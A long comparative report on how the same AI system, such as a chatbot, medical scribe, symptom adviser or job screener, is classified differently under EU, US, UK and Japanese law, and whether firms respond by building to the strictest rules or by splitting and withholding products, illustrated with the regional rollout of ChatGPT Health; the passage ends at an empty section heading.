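# How the same AI system is classified differently across countries, and what that does to safety practice

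## How one AI system comes to have several legal classes

Governments regulate artificial intelligence largely by assigning each system to a legal class, such as medical device, high-risk AI system or ordinary software. The class determines what the maker must do before and after sale. Countries define these classes differently, so the same model or product, with the same functions, can carry heavy duties in one jurisdiction and almost none in another. The differences are clearest in health care, where newer AI laws now apply in addition to decades-old device law.

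The word "classification" covers two decisions. The first, qualification, is whether a product falls into a regulated category at all, such as medical devices. The second, classification in the strict sense, assigns a risk class to a product that qualifies. Most comparisons between countries use the word loosely to mean the whole legal label. Each decision depends on a trigger, the fact that puts a system in its class, such as the purpose its maker claims for it or the amount of computing used to train it.

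Safety practice is what a firm does to prevent and detect harm: testing, limits on the design, documentation, monitoring after release and incident reporting. A firm's legal duties to do these things depend on how its system is classified. Whether its actual conduct also depends on the classification is harder to establish.

### One model, five products

A language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of it. Its developer, or the developer's customers, could sell the same model as a general chatbot, a note-taker that writes up doctors' consultations, an adviser to patients who describe their symptoms, or a screener of job applications. The developer could also release it as a file that anyone may download and run. The table gives the rough legal position for these five cases in late 2026.

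| Product | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Transparency duties; separate duties on the maker of the underlying model | No federal AI class; general law | No AI class; general law | Guidance without penalties |
| Note-taker for doctors | Outside device law if it only transcribes; contested once it summarises | Outside device law where it only keeps records or supports administration | Outside device law if it only transcribes; borderline once it summarises | Outside device law if it only keeps records |
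| Symptom adviser for patients | Medical device, normally Class IIa or higher, and high-risk AI | Medical device, though the regulator may choose not to enforce | Medical device, Class I or IIa | Medical device, unless a fault could hardly affect health |
| Screener of job applicants | High-risk AI | No federal AI class; employment law and some state rules | No AI class; equality and data protection law | Guidance without penalties; general law |
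| Downloadable model | General-purpose AI model | No federal AI class; some state law | No AI class | Guidance without penalties |

Outside Europe, most cells in the table hold general law or guidance. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compared the official AI instruments of eight jurisdictions up to August 2026. According to the paper, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and its states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses. The UK relies on its existing sector regulators. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private firms. Elsewhere in Asia, South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute, while Singapore prefers nonbinding tools. The comparison covers official documents and does not estimate enforcement.

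### The triggers

Intended purpose, the use a manufacturer claims for a product, is the main trigger in medical device law. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of EU member states' representatives, applies this test to software in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The evidence of purpose is what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. Word processing, staff planning and fitness apps fall outside device law, but an app that lets people with schizophrenia track symptoms and receive personal interventions falls inside it. The committee stresses that risk of harm does not determine whether software qualifies as a device. So a chatbot that millions of people ask about chest pain can fall outside device law even though a little-used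 app with a medical claim falls inside it.

Field of use matters more in the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that covers AI across all sectors. Its Annex III lists eight areas, including hiring, in which a system counts as high-risk. Chakraborty and Setty (2026) note in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* that a provider can claim an exception for a system that performs only a narrow task or tidies up work a person has already done. Purpose also matters, because a customer who turns a general system into a high-risk one legally becomes its provider. Under the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original developer must then disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence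 in the terms of use can determine whether safety information reaches companies further down the supply chain.

A system's capabilities can determine its legal class even if its maker claims nothing about them. The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models above a threshold of training compute. The 2026 amendments added a different kind of capability test to the EU's list of banned practices. It is now unlawful to market a system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The class of these systems therefore depends directly on the provider's safety practice, which is rare.

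The number of users also matters. The EU's Digital Services Act has a special category for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users. When a chatbot becomes part of such a service, only the European Commission's AI Office can enforce the AI Act against its provider. The office also has sole enforcement power when one firm develops both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include medical devices. So the AI Office oversees a job screener made by the model's own developer, while a national authority oversees a rival screener that runs on a licensed copy of the model.

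Finally, which laws apply depends on whether a system has been released. Device law applies when a manufacturer first makes a product available on the market or ready for use. Most EU duties on general-purpose models likewise begin when the provider places the model on the market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. An employer who builds a hiring tool for its own use is still covered, because the AI Act also applies to putting a system into service for oneself. Chakraborty and Setty point out that the Act also applies to any organisation whose system's outputs people use in the EU, wherever the organisation is based.

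### Device classes, step by step

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which the law defines as products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Congress added exclusions to this definition in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. An FDA slide deck lists five: administrative support of a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer or display of data, and some clinical decision support. A plain note-taker fits most naturally under administration or records.

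Decision support software gives recommendations about patients, and it escapes only if it meets four conditions together, which the agency sets out in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments.
2. It works on medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports recommendations to a health care professional.
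4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

A tool that reads a patient's record and lists approved asthma treatments is outside device law if it shows the reasons for its suggestions. A sepsis alarm is a device, in part because nobody has time to check the reasons behind it. The symptom adviser is also a device, because software that advises patients or caregivers always fails the third condition.

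The fourth condition excludes software only if its developers disclose the basis for its advice. FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It remains a device because the doctor cannot see which inputs it used, whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the advice. Congress also withheld the exclusion from software that meets the criteria for the highest device class, and it let the health secretary order a function back under device law after finding that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

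An AI system receives a US class number only after these steps. Class I devices face general controls such as registration and quality rules. Class II devices also face special controls for their device type, and usually a review in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices require approval based on evidence of safety and effectiveness.

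The EU starts with a similar question about purpose. The flow chart in the European Commission's *Is your software a Medical Device?* then includes, among other things, a check on whether the software does more with data than store, archive or communicate it. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sets the class of software that qualifies as a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or therapy is Class IIa. It is Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is Class IIa, or IIb where changes in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other qualifying software is Class I.

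Sources disagree about how much software falls under "everything else". According to Sidley's *Software as Medical Device New European Commission Guidance* (2019), a law firm's note, the MDCG guidance makes IIa the default for all device software. A decision tree from the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, still puts some software in Class I. *AI as a medical device* (Caird and Trösser, 2025) allows Class I only in exceptional cases, such as apps that help a patient live healthily. All three readings are a large change from the earlier EU directive, under which software that informs diagnosis or therapy was typically Class I, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24 Examples for Software Classification of Software as a Medical Device*.

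Great Britain still uses the directive's scheme, which its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 carried into national law, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Under the British scheme, software counts as an "active" device, one that runs on a source of energy, and two rules usually determine its class. Rule 10 puts active diagnostic devices in Class IIa if they allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes, and in Class IIb if variations in those processes could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 12 puts all remaining active devices in Class I, including programs that inform a doctor's decision without making a direct diagnosis. Such a program is Class IIa under the EU's Rule 11, and it may not be a device at all in the United States.

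| Class | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The maker checks its own product; most types need no filing before sale | The maker checks its own product | The maker checks its own product and registers it with the national regulator |
| II (US); IIa and IIb (EU, GB) | FDA reviews most types before sale | A notified body, an independent assessor under a member state's supervision | A UK approved body, or an EU notified body for products with the EU's CE mark |
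| III | FDA approves the product on full evidence | A notified body, under the closest scrutiny | As for Class II, under the closest scrutiny |

Class numbers are not equivalent across countries. A US Class II product has usually been reviewed by a government agency, and an EU Class IIa product by a private or semi-private assessor hired by the manufacturer. Even within one country, the number is only a rough guide to danger. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) states that a Class I device is not necessarily "low risk" for the purposes of its wellness policy. Tanning lamps, which raise the risk of skin cancer, were in Class I until FDA moved them to Class II in 2014. Some types of Class II device can be sold without first notifying the agency.

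### Same words, different readings

Some of these differences come from the text of the law. The EU's definition of a device covers software for "prediction" and "prognosis", words missing from the old directive and therefore from British law. Rule 11 also has no British counterpart. Others arise because authorities interpret similar words differently. British and EU law both make a note-taker's status depend on its medical purpose. But in March 2026 Chakraborty and Setty wrote that an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, is not currently a device under EU law, while Caird and Trösser thought that a scribe that summarises may already be one in Britain, where the health service had urgently halted the use of scribes below Class I. Chakraborty and Setty add that a scribe would be high-risk AI once it affected how people interpret medical data. This claim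 looks weaker than they suggest. Annex III's health entries concern matters such as emergency triage and access to public services, so a scribe would normally have to become a device before it counted as high-risk.

The United States is the clearest example of a changed interpretation. The statutory exclusion for decision support has stood since 2016, but FDA has issued four successive interpretations of it. Industry objected to a 2017 draft as overreach, and a 2019 draft was more lenient, according to the conference report in RAPS's *Convergence*. The final 2022 version tightened the policy again, and a trade coalition petitioned FDA to withdraw it.

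On 6 January 2026 FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision-support software and revised its policy on wellness products. It reissued the new decision-support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction. Two lawyers, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compared the old and new texts in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* and singled out the change for software that gives one answer. In 2022 FDA treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. It still holds that a single specific output fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce device law where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy covers a score for future heart trouble based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does not cover the same score for the next 24 hours, or one that adds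 genetic data without established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell where the cutoff falls between those time frames.

Under this "enforcement discretion", unlike under exclusion, the product remains a device in law. The agency has only chosen not to enforce device requirements against it, and can reverse that choice without going to Congress.

The wellness guidance works in a similar way for low-risk products that make no medical claims. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease is outside the device definition by statute, while software that links lifestyle to a disease falls under enforcement discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* sets out this split in a table. Classification depends almost entirely on how claims are worded. The policy covers a product that tracks sleep, work and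 exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety" as part of a healthy lifestyle, but not one that "helps treat an anxiety disorder". FDA now also allows wearables to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose by non-invasive sensing as a wellness function, on conditions that include no disease claims, no guidance on treatment and no clinical-looking values without validation. Gonzalez and Newberger read this as a reversal of a warning letter in which the agency had told the wearables company WHOOP that measuring blood pressure was inherently diagnostic.

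Observers disagree about how much changed. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented both documents as cutting unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the change is limited because many existing policies survive, whereas Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) describes a lean towards deregulation. The size of the change depends on the product. Many tools that give a doctor a single recommendation no longer need clearance. Little has changed for the symptom adviser, because software that advises patients is still a device, subject to older policies on low-risk functions. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think FDA was often too cautious about low-risk software, still worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. They also find it unusual that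 the agency made such significant changes without asking for public comment.

### The AI Act's tiers and dates

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and handles general-purpose models separately. An amending regulation changed the Act's timetable when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, so much of the older commentary gives the wrong dates for high-risk systems.

| Category | Which of the five products | Duties apply from |
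|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | None as described | 2 February 2025; two additions from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The downloadable model, and the model beneath the others | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | The chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk, by field of use (Annex III) | The job screener | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, by product law (Annex I) | The symptom adviser | 2 August 2028 |
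| Minimal risk | A note-taker that only transcribes | No specific duties |

Lawmakers moved the two high-risk dates back by 16 and 12 months, explaining that technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models were already in force and remained so. The list of banned practices grew from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended text. Generators of synthetic text, images or sound that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to mark their output as artificial.

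The categories can overlap. Chakraborty and Setty caution against treating the transparency duties as a separate "limited risk" tier, because a system that supports clinical decisions and also talks to patients is high-risk and subject to the transparency duties too.

Under the AI Act, an AI product covered by the device regulation is high-risk if that regulation requires an outside body to assess it, which in practice means Class IIa and above. Rule 11, which sets the device class of software, therefore also helps determine whether medical software is high-risk. A firm that successfully argues its software belongs in Class I rather than IIa avoids both the device regulation's stricter requirements and the AI Act's high-risk duties. Neither the United States nor Britain has an equivalent link between device class and AI regulation.

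The content of those obligations is not yet settled. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit the matching requirements of the AI Act. The European Union also narrowed the term "safety component", the other route by which AI inside a regulated product becomes high-risk. A component that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. Language models change often, so whether the rules cover those already on the market will depend heavily on what counts as "significant".

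### From class to conduct

An AI system's legal class greatly affects which safety measures the law requires. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU must manage risk, govern its data, document the system, provide for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. For US makers covered by its wellness policy, FDA does not enforce requirements for registration, premarket review, labelling, quality systems or adverse event reporting. FDA says that being covered by the policy is not evidence that a product is safe or effective. A firm may still test thoroughly when the law does not require it, or produce every required document without changing the product.

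When one product falls into several legal classes, the effect on safety practice depends largely on how firms respond. They may converge, building one version to the strictest rules that apply anywhere and offering it everywhere, in which case strict law in one place raises safety practice in others. They may split, offering different versions or features in different jurisdictions, or withhold the product from a jurisdiction temporarily or permanently. Users in each country then get roughly the protection their own law provides, and some get no product. Firms may also try to change the class itself, either by forum shopping, which means picking the country or authority with the lighter or faster rules, or by relabelling, which means changing claims or removing a feature so that the product falls into a lighter class or none. One company can combine these responses for one model, for example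 by training it to a single standard worldwide, keeping a health feature out of the EU and selling that feature in the United States as a wellness product.

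## The view that firms build once, to the strictest rules

According to the best-known theory of how firms respond to laws that differ across markets, a company that must meet strict rules in one large market will often meet them everywhere, because making one product costs less than making two.

### From California to Brussels

The idea began with cars. US federal law has long let California set tighter exhaust limits than other states. The Californian market was too large to abandon, so carmakers learned to build cleaner cars for it, and in 1990 Congress tightened national limits towards California's. The political scientist David Vogel named this pattern the "California effect" in the 1995 book *Trading Up*. Vogel argued that firms wanted access to a rich market with strict rules, and that once they had paid to meet those rules, they had a reason to lobby for imposing them on their rivals.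 Vogel was answering a common fear that states would compete for business by loosening their rules.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, extended the argument to the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, and called it the Brussels effect. Bradford's claim concerns firms first and governments second. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, quotes Bradford's view that "market forces alone are often sufficient" to turn an EU standard into a global one. The theory has five conditions, which Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out:

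1. The EU market is large enough that firms want to be in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to design rules and impose them across its market.
3. The rules are so strict that a product which meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
4. The target is inelastic, meaning that regulation does not greatly change demand for the product.
5. The product is non-divisible, so the firm cannot simply make one line for the EU and another for everyone else.

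Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes inelasticity from the producer's side, as a firm's limited ability to divert its business away from the regulating market. Both versions fit AI fairly well. A developer can move its laboratory out of Europe but not its European customers, and the AI Act covers systems that reach them. Market size and inelasticity explain only why a firm stays in Europe and complies there. Whether it also applies European rules in other countries depends mostly on non-divisibility, and most of the dispute about AI concerns that condition.

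People also use the phrase "Brussels effect" loosely. Greenleaf separates four meanings: EU law that applies directly to foreign firms, foreign legislatures copying EU law, firms voluntarily extending EU rules to their global operations, and international agreements or standards that incorporate EU policy. Only the voluntary extension is convergence. An American company that follows the AI Act for its European customers is obeying a law that binds it. It would be evidence for the theory if the company also gave customers in Texas or Tokyo the same protection.

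Almada doubts that the AI Act meets the condition on strictness. In earlier work with Anca Radu, Almada argued that the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights, so its Act may not be stricter than what other jurisdictions adopt. A firm could then comply with the Act and still break the law elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed application of the theory to AI, had set a weaker condition, under which EU rules need to be stricter only on some dimensions. That condition still allows a partial effect, but it also means that the strictest rules may come from several jurisdictions at once. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that China had regulated recommender systems sooner and more stringently than the EU was likely to.

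### Why AI development can favour one version

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the firm's decision as a tree. The firm first decides whether to stay in the EU market, and then whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a second, non-compliant one for other countries. In practice it weighs both together. The outcome depends heavily on what they call the "fork", the stage of production at which the two versions must diverge. A developer designs a system, collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular uses, tests it, builds an interface and monitors how it performs. The earlier the fork, the more of this work the firm must do twice.

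The cost of training is the main reason to avoid splitting a model into separate versions early in development. Software is expensive to develop and cheap to distribute, and large AI models are an extreme case. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, at about $4.6 million, and reported that the computing power used to train leading models had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. A developer spreads this cost over all its customers. If a law requires different training data, or robustness that only new training can provide, a second version means a second training run. The firm may also lose some of the benefit of scale, because each version has fewer users whose data could improve it.

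Safety work has a similar cost structure. To sell in Europe, a firm may have to set up a risk management system, write tests and change how it approves launches. Applying the same process to the same model elsewhere then adds little cost. A second version needs its own documents, record of faults and tests, since results for one version do not establish that the other is safe. The firm must also work out which customers get which version, although Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap because checking internet addresses or using a separate app store may be enough.

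These savings disappear when a firm can comply at the end of the process. After the rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer can likewise add a filter, a warning or a refusal for European users without retraining the model. So the cost of training is a strong reason to train only one model, but a much weaker reason to offer the same product everywhere. Choices about training data are likely to reach users in every country, while features and warnings may still differ.

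Some safety costs also rise with the number of customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators in 2021, a workforce that has to grow with the user base unless software takes over the task. Human oversight and monitoring after sale may need more staff for each new market, so a firm that pays for them in Europe would have to pay again to provide them elsewhere.

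### The choice as arithmetic

A small example with invented numbers shows how these costs interact. Suppose a firm earns 30 in a strict market and 70 elsewhere. Complying with the strict rules costs 10, once. The features that those rules require make the product slightly less attractive, so that selling the strict version elsewhere loses 5% of revenue there, or 3.5. Building and maintaining a second version costs 6. The firm has four choices:

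- One global version earns 100 − 10 − 3.5 = 86.5.
- Two versions earn 100 − 10 − 6 = 84.
- Withholding the product from the strict market earns 70.
- Removing the feature that triggers the strict class, in the strict market only, loses 20% of revenue there and costs 2 to do. It earns 24 + 70 − 2 = 92.

Convergence beats splitting and withholding, as the theory predicts, but it does not beat removing the feature. The decision tree leaves out that option because Siegmann and Anderljung assume that a firm in the EU market offers a product the rules cover. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

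| Choice | Starting numbers | Second version costs 2 | Compliance costs 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global version | 86.5 | 86.5 | 61.5 |
| Two versions | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Withholding | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Removing the feature in the strict market | 92 | 92 | 92 |

If a second version costs only 2, the firm earns more by selling two versions than by selling one global version. If compliance costs 35, it earns most by withholding the system from the strict market, because that market brings in less than it costs to serve.

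A firm pays the cost of compliance whether it builds one version or two, so a higher cost can drive it out of the market but will not by itself make it build a second version. It will build one if doing so costs less than the sales it would lose by selling the strict version elsewhere. Larger sales outside the strict market therefore make a second version more worthwhile. If those sales doubled to 140, the firm would lose 7 by selling the strict version there, more than the 6 that a second version costs, and it would split.

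Two of the assumptions are especially doubtful. The first is that compliance is a one-off cost. If 6 of the 10 instead pays for staff whose number grows with sales, extending the same oversight to the rest of the world would cost another 14, and one global version would earn 72.5 against 84 for two. The second is that customers elsewhere dislike the strict features. If they valued them enough to spend 5% more, one version would earn 93.5, more than the firm would earn even by removing the feature. Siegmann and Anderljung consider this possible, and note that the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, already signals quality to buyers in Australia and New Zealand.

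Removing the feature is also not always practical. A wellness app can drop a claim about blood pressure and keep most of its users, but a symptom adviser that stops giving advice has little left to sell. With the starting numbers, one global version becomes the better choice if removing the feature would lose the firm more than about 38% of its revenue in the strict market.

The European Commission's impact assessment for the draft AI Act estimated that compliance would add a theoretical maximum of 6–10% to the investment in a high-risk system, while a study the Commission had ordered put the figure as high as 17%. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published by a US technology policy institute, argues that compliance costs and potential fines fall disproportionately on American firms and could deter them from investing in AI. If the costs are that high, firms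 leave the EU market and the Brussels effect fails. If the costs are low enough for firms to stay, the cost of building a second version determines which version other countries get.

### Which duties would spread

Siegmann and Anderljung expected only parts of the Act to spread. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft, under which they expected 5–15% of the EU's AI market to count as high-risk. They thought convergence was most likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers and, with less confidence, for legal technology and some biometric systems. They thought it unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses, whose markets are already regional. They expected the duties most likely to spread to be those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Firms might also build large general-purpose models to EU requirements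 so that products made from them would comply by default, although the draft did not yet regulate such models.

The same year, Alex Engler went through the draft sector by sector in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* and reached a more cautious conclusion. Engler agreed that the effect would be clear for AI inside regulated products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, because goods are cheaper to make on one production line than on two. But he expected exporters, international standards bodies and foreign governments to shape the detailed requirements, so the EU would not set the rules alone. The production-line argument is also weaker for software that is itself the medical device. A note-taker has no production line, and its maker can switch off a function for one country, as Tesla did.

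Engler argued that in hiring, credit and education, a firm's decision to follow the Act worldwide would depend on whether its system was part of an international platform. LinkedIn recommends candidates using data from a single worldwide network, so its owner, Microsoft, would find it hard to isolate a European model. A contractor that builds separate screening tools for separate employers, often in different languages, can follow the Act only for European employers. Engler thought such a contractor might keep performance logs everywhere, because logging costs little once it is built, but would probably skip expensive work such as data cleaning, human oversight and active quality management where no regulator could check.

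Siegmann and Anderljung replied that the LinkedIn example holds only where a duty requires deep changes to the system. Where fine-tuning, filtering or human oversight is enough, even a global platform can comply in Europe alone. The theory's supporters are thus more doubtful than its critic that firms will apply such rules worldwide, and they also disagree with him about the rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI. Engler expected most websites to show the notice worldwide, since adding it is trivial, though apps made for particular countries might not. Siegmann and Anderljung answered that showing it only to Europeans is also trivial. Both the cost of a second version and the loss from convergence are close to zero, so the theory gives no firm prediction, and the outcome depends on whether customers come to expect the notice.

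These arguments imply that safety practices would converge unevenly across countries. Work on training data, robustness and documentation would reach users outside Europe, since a firm does it once for the whole model. Human oversight and monitoring would spread less, because they cost money in each market. Incident reporting is even less likely to spread, because firms must report to a particular authority, and many countries have no authority that asks for such reports.

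### A standard that keeps moving

Building to the strictest rules also requires those rules to be definite enough to follow. Crum doubts that the AI Act's rules are, because they are largely procedural and leave much to later decisions. Crum thinks "experimentalist governance", a theory from the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, fits better. In this theory, independent jurisdictions face a common problem without knowing which instruments work. Each tries its own, watches the others and copies selectively. The EU then both influences other regulators and learns from them, and their rules may converge later or stay different.

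The technical standards for high-risk systems are late, which supports Crum's point in August 2025 that the rules are unsettled. A firm that wants to build to the rules therefore lacks part of the specification. Procedural rules may still spread to other countries. A company can run one risk management process everywhere even while the law leaves open what counts as acceptable risk, and Siegmann and Anderljung had put risk management among the duties most likely to spread. Crum also observes that companies need regulation to create trust in AI because they cannot guarantee it on their own. Crum counts this as a difference from earlier digital laws, but it also gives firms a reason to advertise European compliance abroad.

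Another objection is that the Brussels effect is less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media, as Mok (2025) argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* Governments now want national AI companies, control over where data stays, and models trained on their own languages and cultures. These demands force developers to make different versions whatever the EU does. Siegmann and Anderljung had already warned that laws that keep data inside a country could have the same result, as could a strict reading of the Act's own rule that training data should suit the place of use.

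Almada adds that firms may resist. Vogel's carmakers had a reason to want strict rules everywhere once they had met them, but an AI company that can cheaply make a separate European version does not, and may lobby other governments not to copy the Act. An opinion article, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, concedes that some American firms responded to earlier digital laws by redesigning only their European services. It argues that the AI Act is different because it controls access to the whole single market, reaches foreign providers and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and because separate governance systems for separate markets would be complex and risky. Market access, legal reach and fines are good reasons to comply in Europe, but only the burden of running separate systems is a reason to comply elsewhere.

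Convergence doesn't require every firm to make the same choice, though. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, which stresses how few countries have copied the Act, allows that a few large technology companies might find it cheaper to build once to EU specifications. Their suppliers would then inherit the requirements by default. This argument is strongest for general-purpose models, because many smaller firms build on them. The frontier safety frameworks that large developers publish offer some evidence on whether they do keep one set of safety practices.

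### How many companies cite the Act

The most recent large dataset on the theory comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charity. Its 2026 analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide found that 47% of the firms citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports in the Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the foundation treats this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though one that is "not yet broad-based". Of the citing firms outside the EU, 35% are American, the largest share of any country, and nearly 40% are information technology companies.

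The 47% is a share of only about 205 companies. In the sample, 13% of companies publicly follow a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those name the AI Act, so about 7% of the sample cites it. Of the 205, roughly 96 are based outside the EU and 34 are American. The sample also leans towards large companies, because the foundation ranked candidates by market value and number of employees. Large companies in its data disclose more about AI governance, so the share citing the Act is probably lower among all firms.

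The 47% should also be compared with the sample as a whole. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the full study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, covers 2,972 companies. Of these, 676 are in Europe outside the UK, including some Swiss and Norwegian firms, so at least 77% of the sample is based outside the EU. Those companies supply less than half of the citations. At least 16% of EU companies cite the Act, compared with about 4% of the others. The Act's influence on disclosures is visible outside the EU, but it is much weaker there.

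A company that cites a law in a public document does not necessarily comply with it. The foundation used a language model to read companies' public disclosures and record only explicit statements. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries. The method covers only what firms choose to publish, so it misses unpublished safety work and cannot confirm that a published commitment has any effect. Signs of working controls were rare: 12.4% of companies reported a policy on human oversight of AI, and 2.7% reported a formal register of their models. According to Hajdari, firms outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on strategy, board oversight and openness about data. But even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

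The data also do not separate voluntary convergence from legal duty, as Greenleaf insists on doing. Hajdari first says that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later describes the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. Many of these 96 or so companies may sell in the EU and so be bound by it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that firms in supply chains linked to the EU often meet the requirements from the start, to avoid costly changes later. This is the reasoning behind building once, but a firm's citation of the Act does not show whether its customers in other countries get the same product, with the same tests and limits, as its customers in Europe.

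The Act plainly covers developers of large general-purpose models and requires them to disclose information about the sources of their training data. But Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that the European Commission questions whether leading companies comply, because their disclosures remain vague. If these firms publish one document worldwide, users outside Europe get the same vague document as users inside it.

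## The view that firms split or withhold their products

A software company can usually switch off a feature in one country faster than it can document the feature for that country's regulator. Skeptics of the Brussels effect start from this fact. If they are right, companies respond to a strict legal classification by removing the feature in that country and leaving the product unchanged everywhere else.

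A company sends every customer the same program and controls individual functions from its servers, using settings called feature flags. It can add or remove a country by editing a list. A firm can therefore drop the one function that would bring heavy regulatory duties and keep selling the rest. In the previous section's cost calculation, that was the most profitable choice unless customers cared a great deal about the function, and few people would cancel a general chatbot because it lacks a health tab.

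A firm can also benefit from staying out of a market until its standards are finished. It avoids paying to meet requirements that may change, and it can learn about the product's faults from customers elsewhere first. The strict regulator receives no test results, monitoring data or incident reports for a product that nobody sells in its territory. Strict classification does not make a risky product safer, though it may protect some people from it.

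### ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate area of its chatbot where people could link medical records, wellness apps and Apple Health (the iPhone's store of fitness and body data) and ask questions about their own results. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the company opened a waitlist to users outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It planned to open the product to all users "in the coming weeks". Only people in the United States could link medical records.

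The wider release took more than six months and reached fewer countries than the waitlist had. In June, OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* still offered the waitlist in every country the company serves except the European ones. On 23 July, OpenAI opened a redesigned version to American adults only, on free and paid plans (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). It has since added devices but no countries. In mid-November, Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) found no timeline for users abroad. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 27 November that the Android version had begun to reach users in the United States, with no date for anyone else.

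OpenAI has said very little about why it excluded some countries from ChatGPT Health. Its January announcement listed them without explanation. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed the exclusion to local regulations requiring additional compliance measures, but did not quote the company. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, came closest to a stated reason, reporting that OpenAI had confirmed people in the UK and EU would have to wait until it had worked through such measures. Neither report identifies the laws. OpenAI's July announcement and its later help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, restrict the product to the United States without giving a reason.

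### Which law, if any

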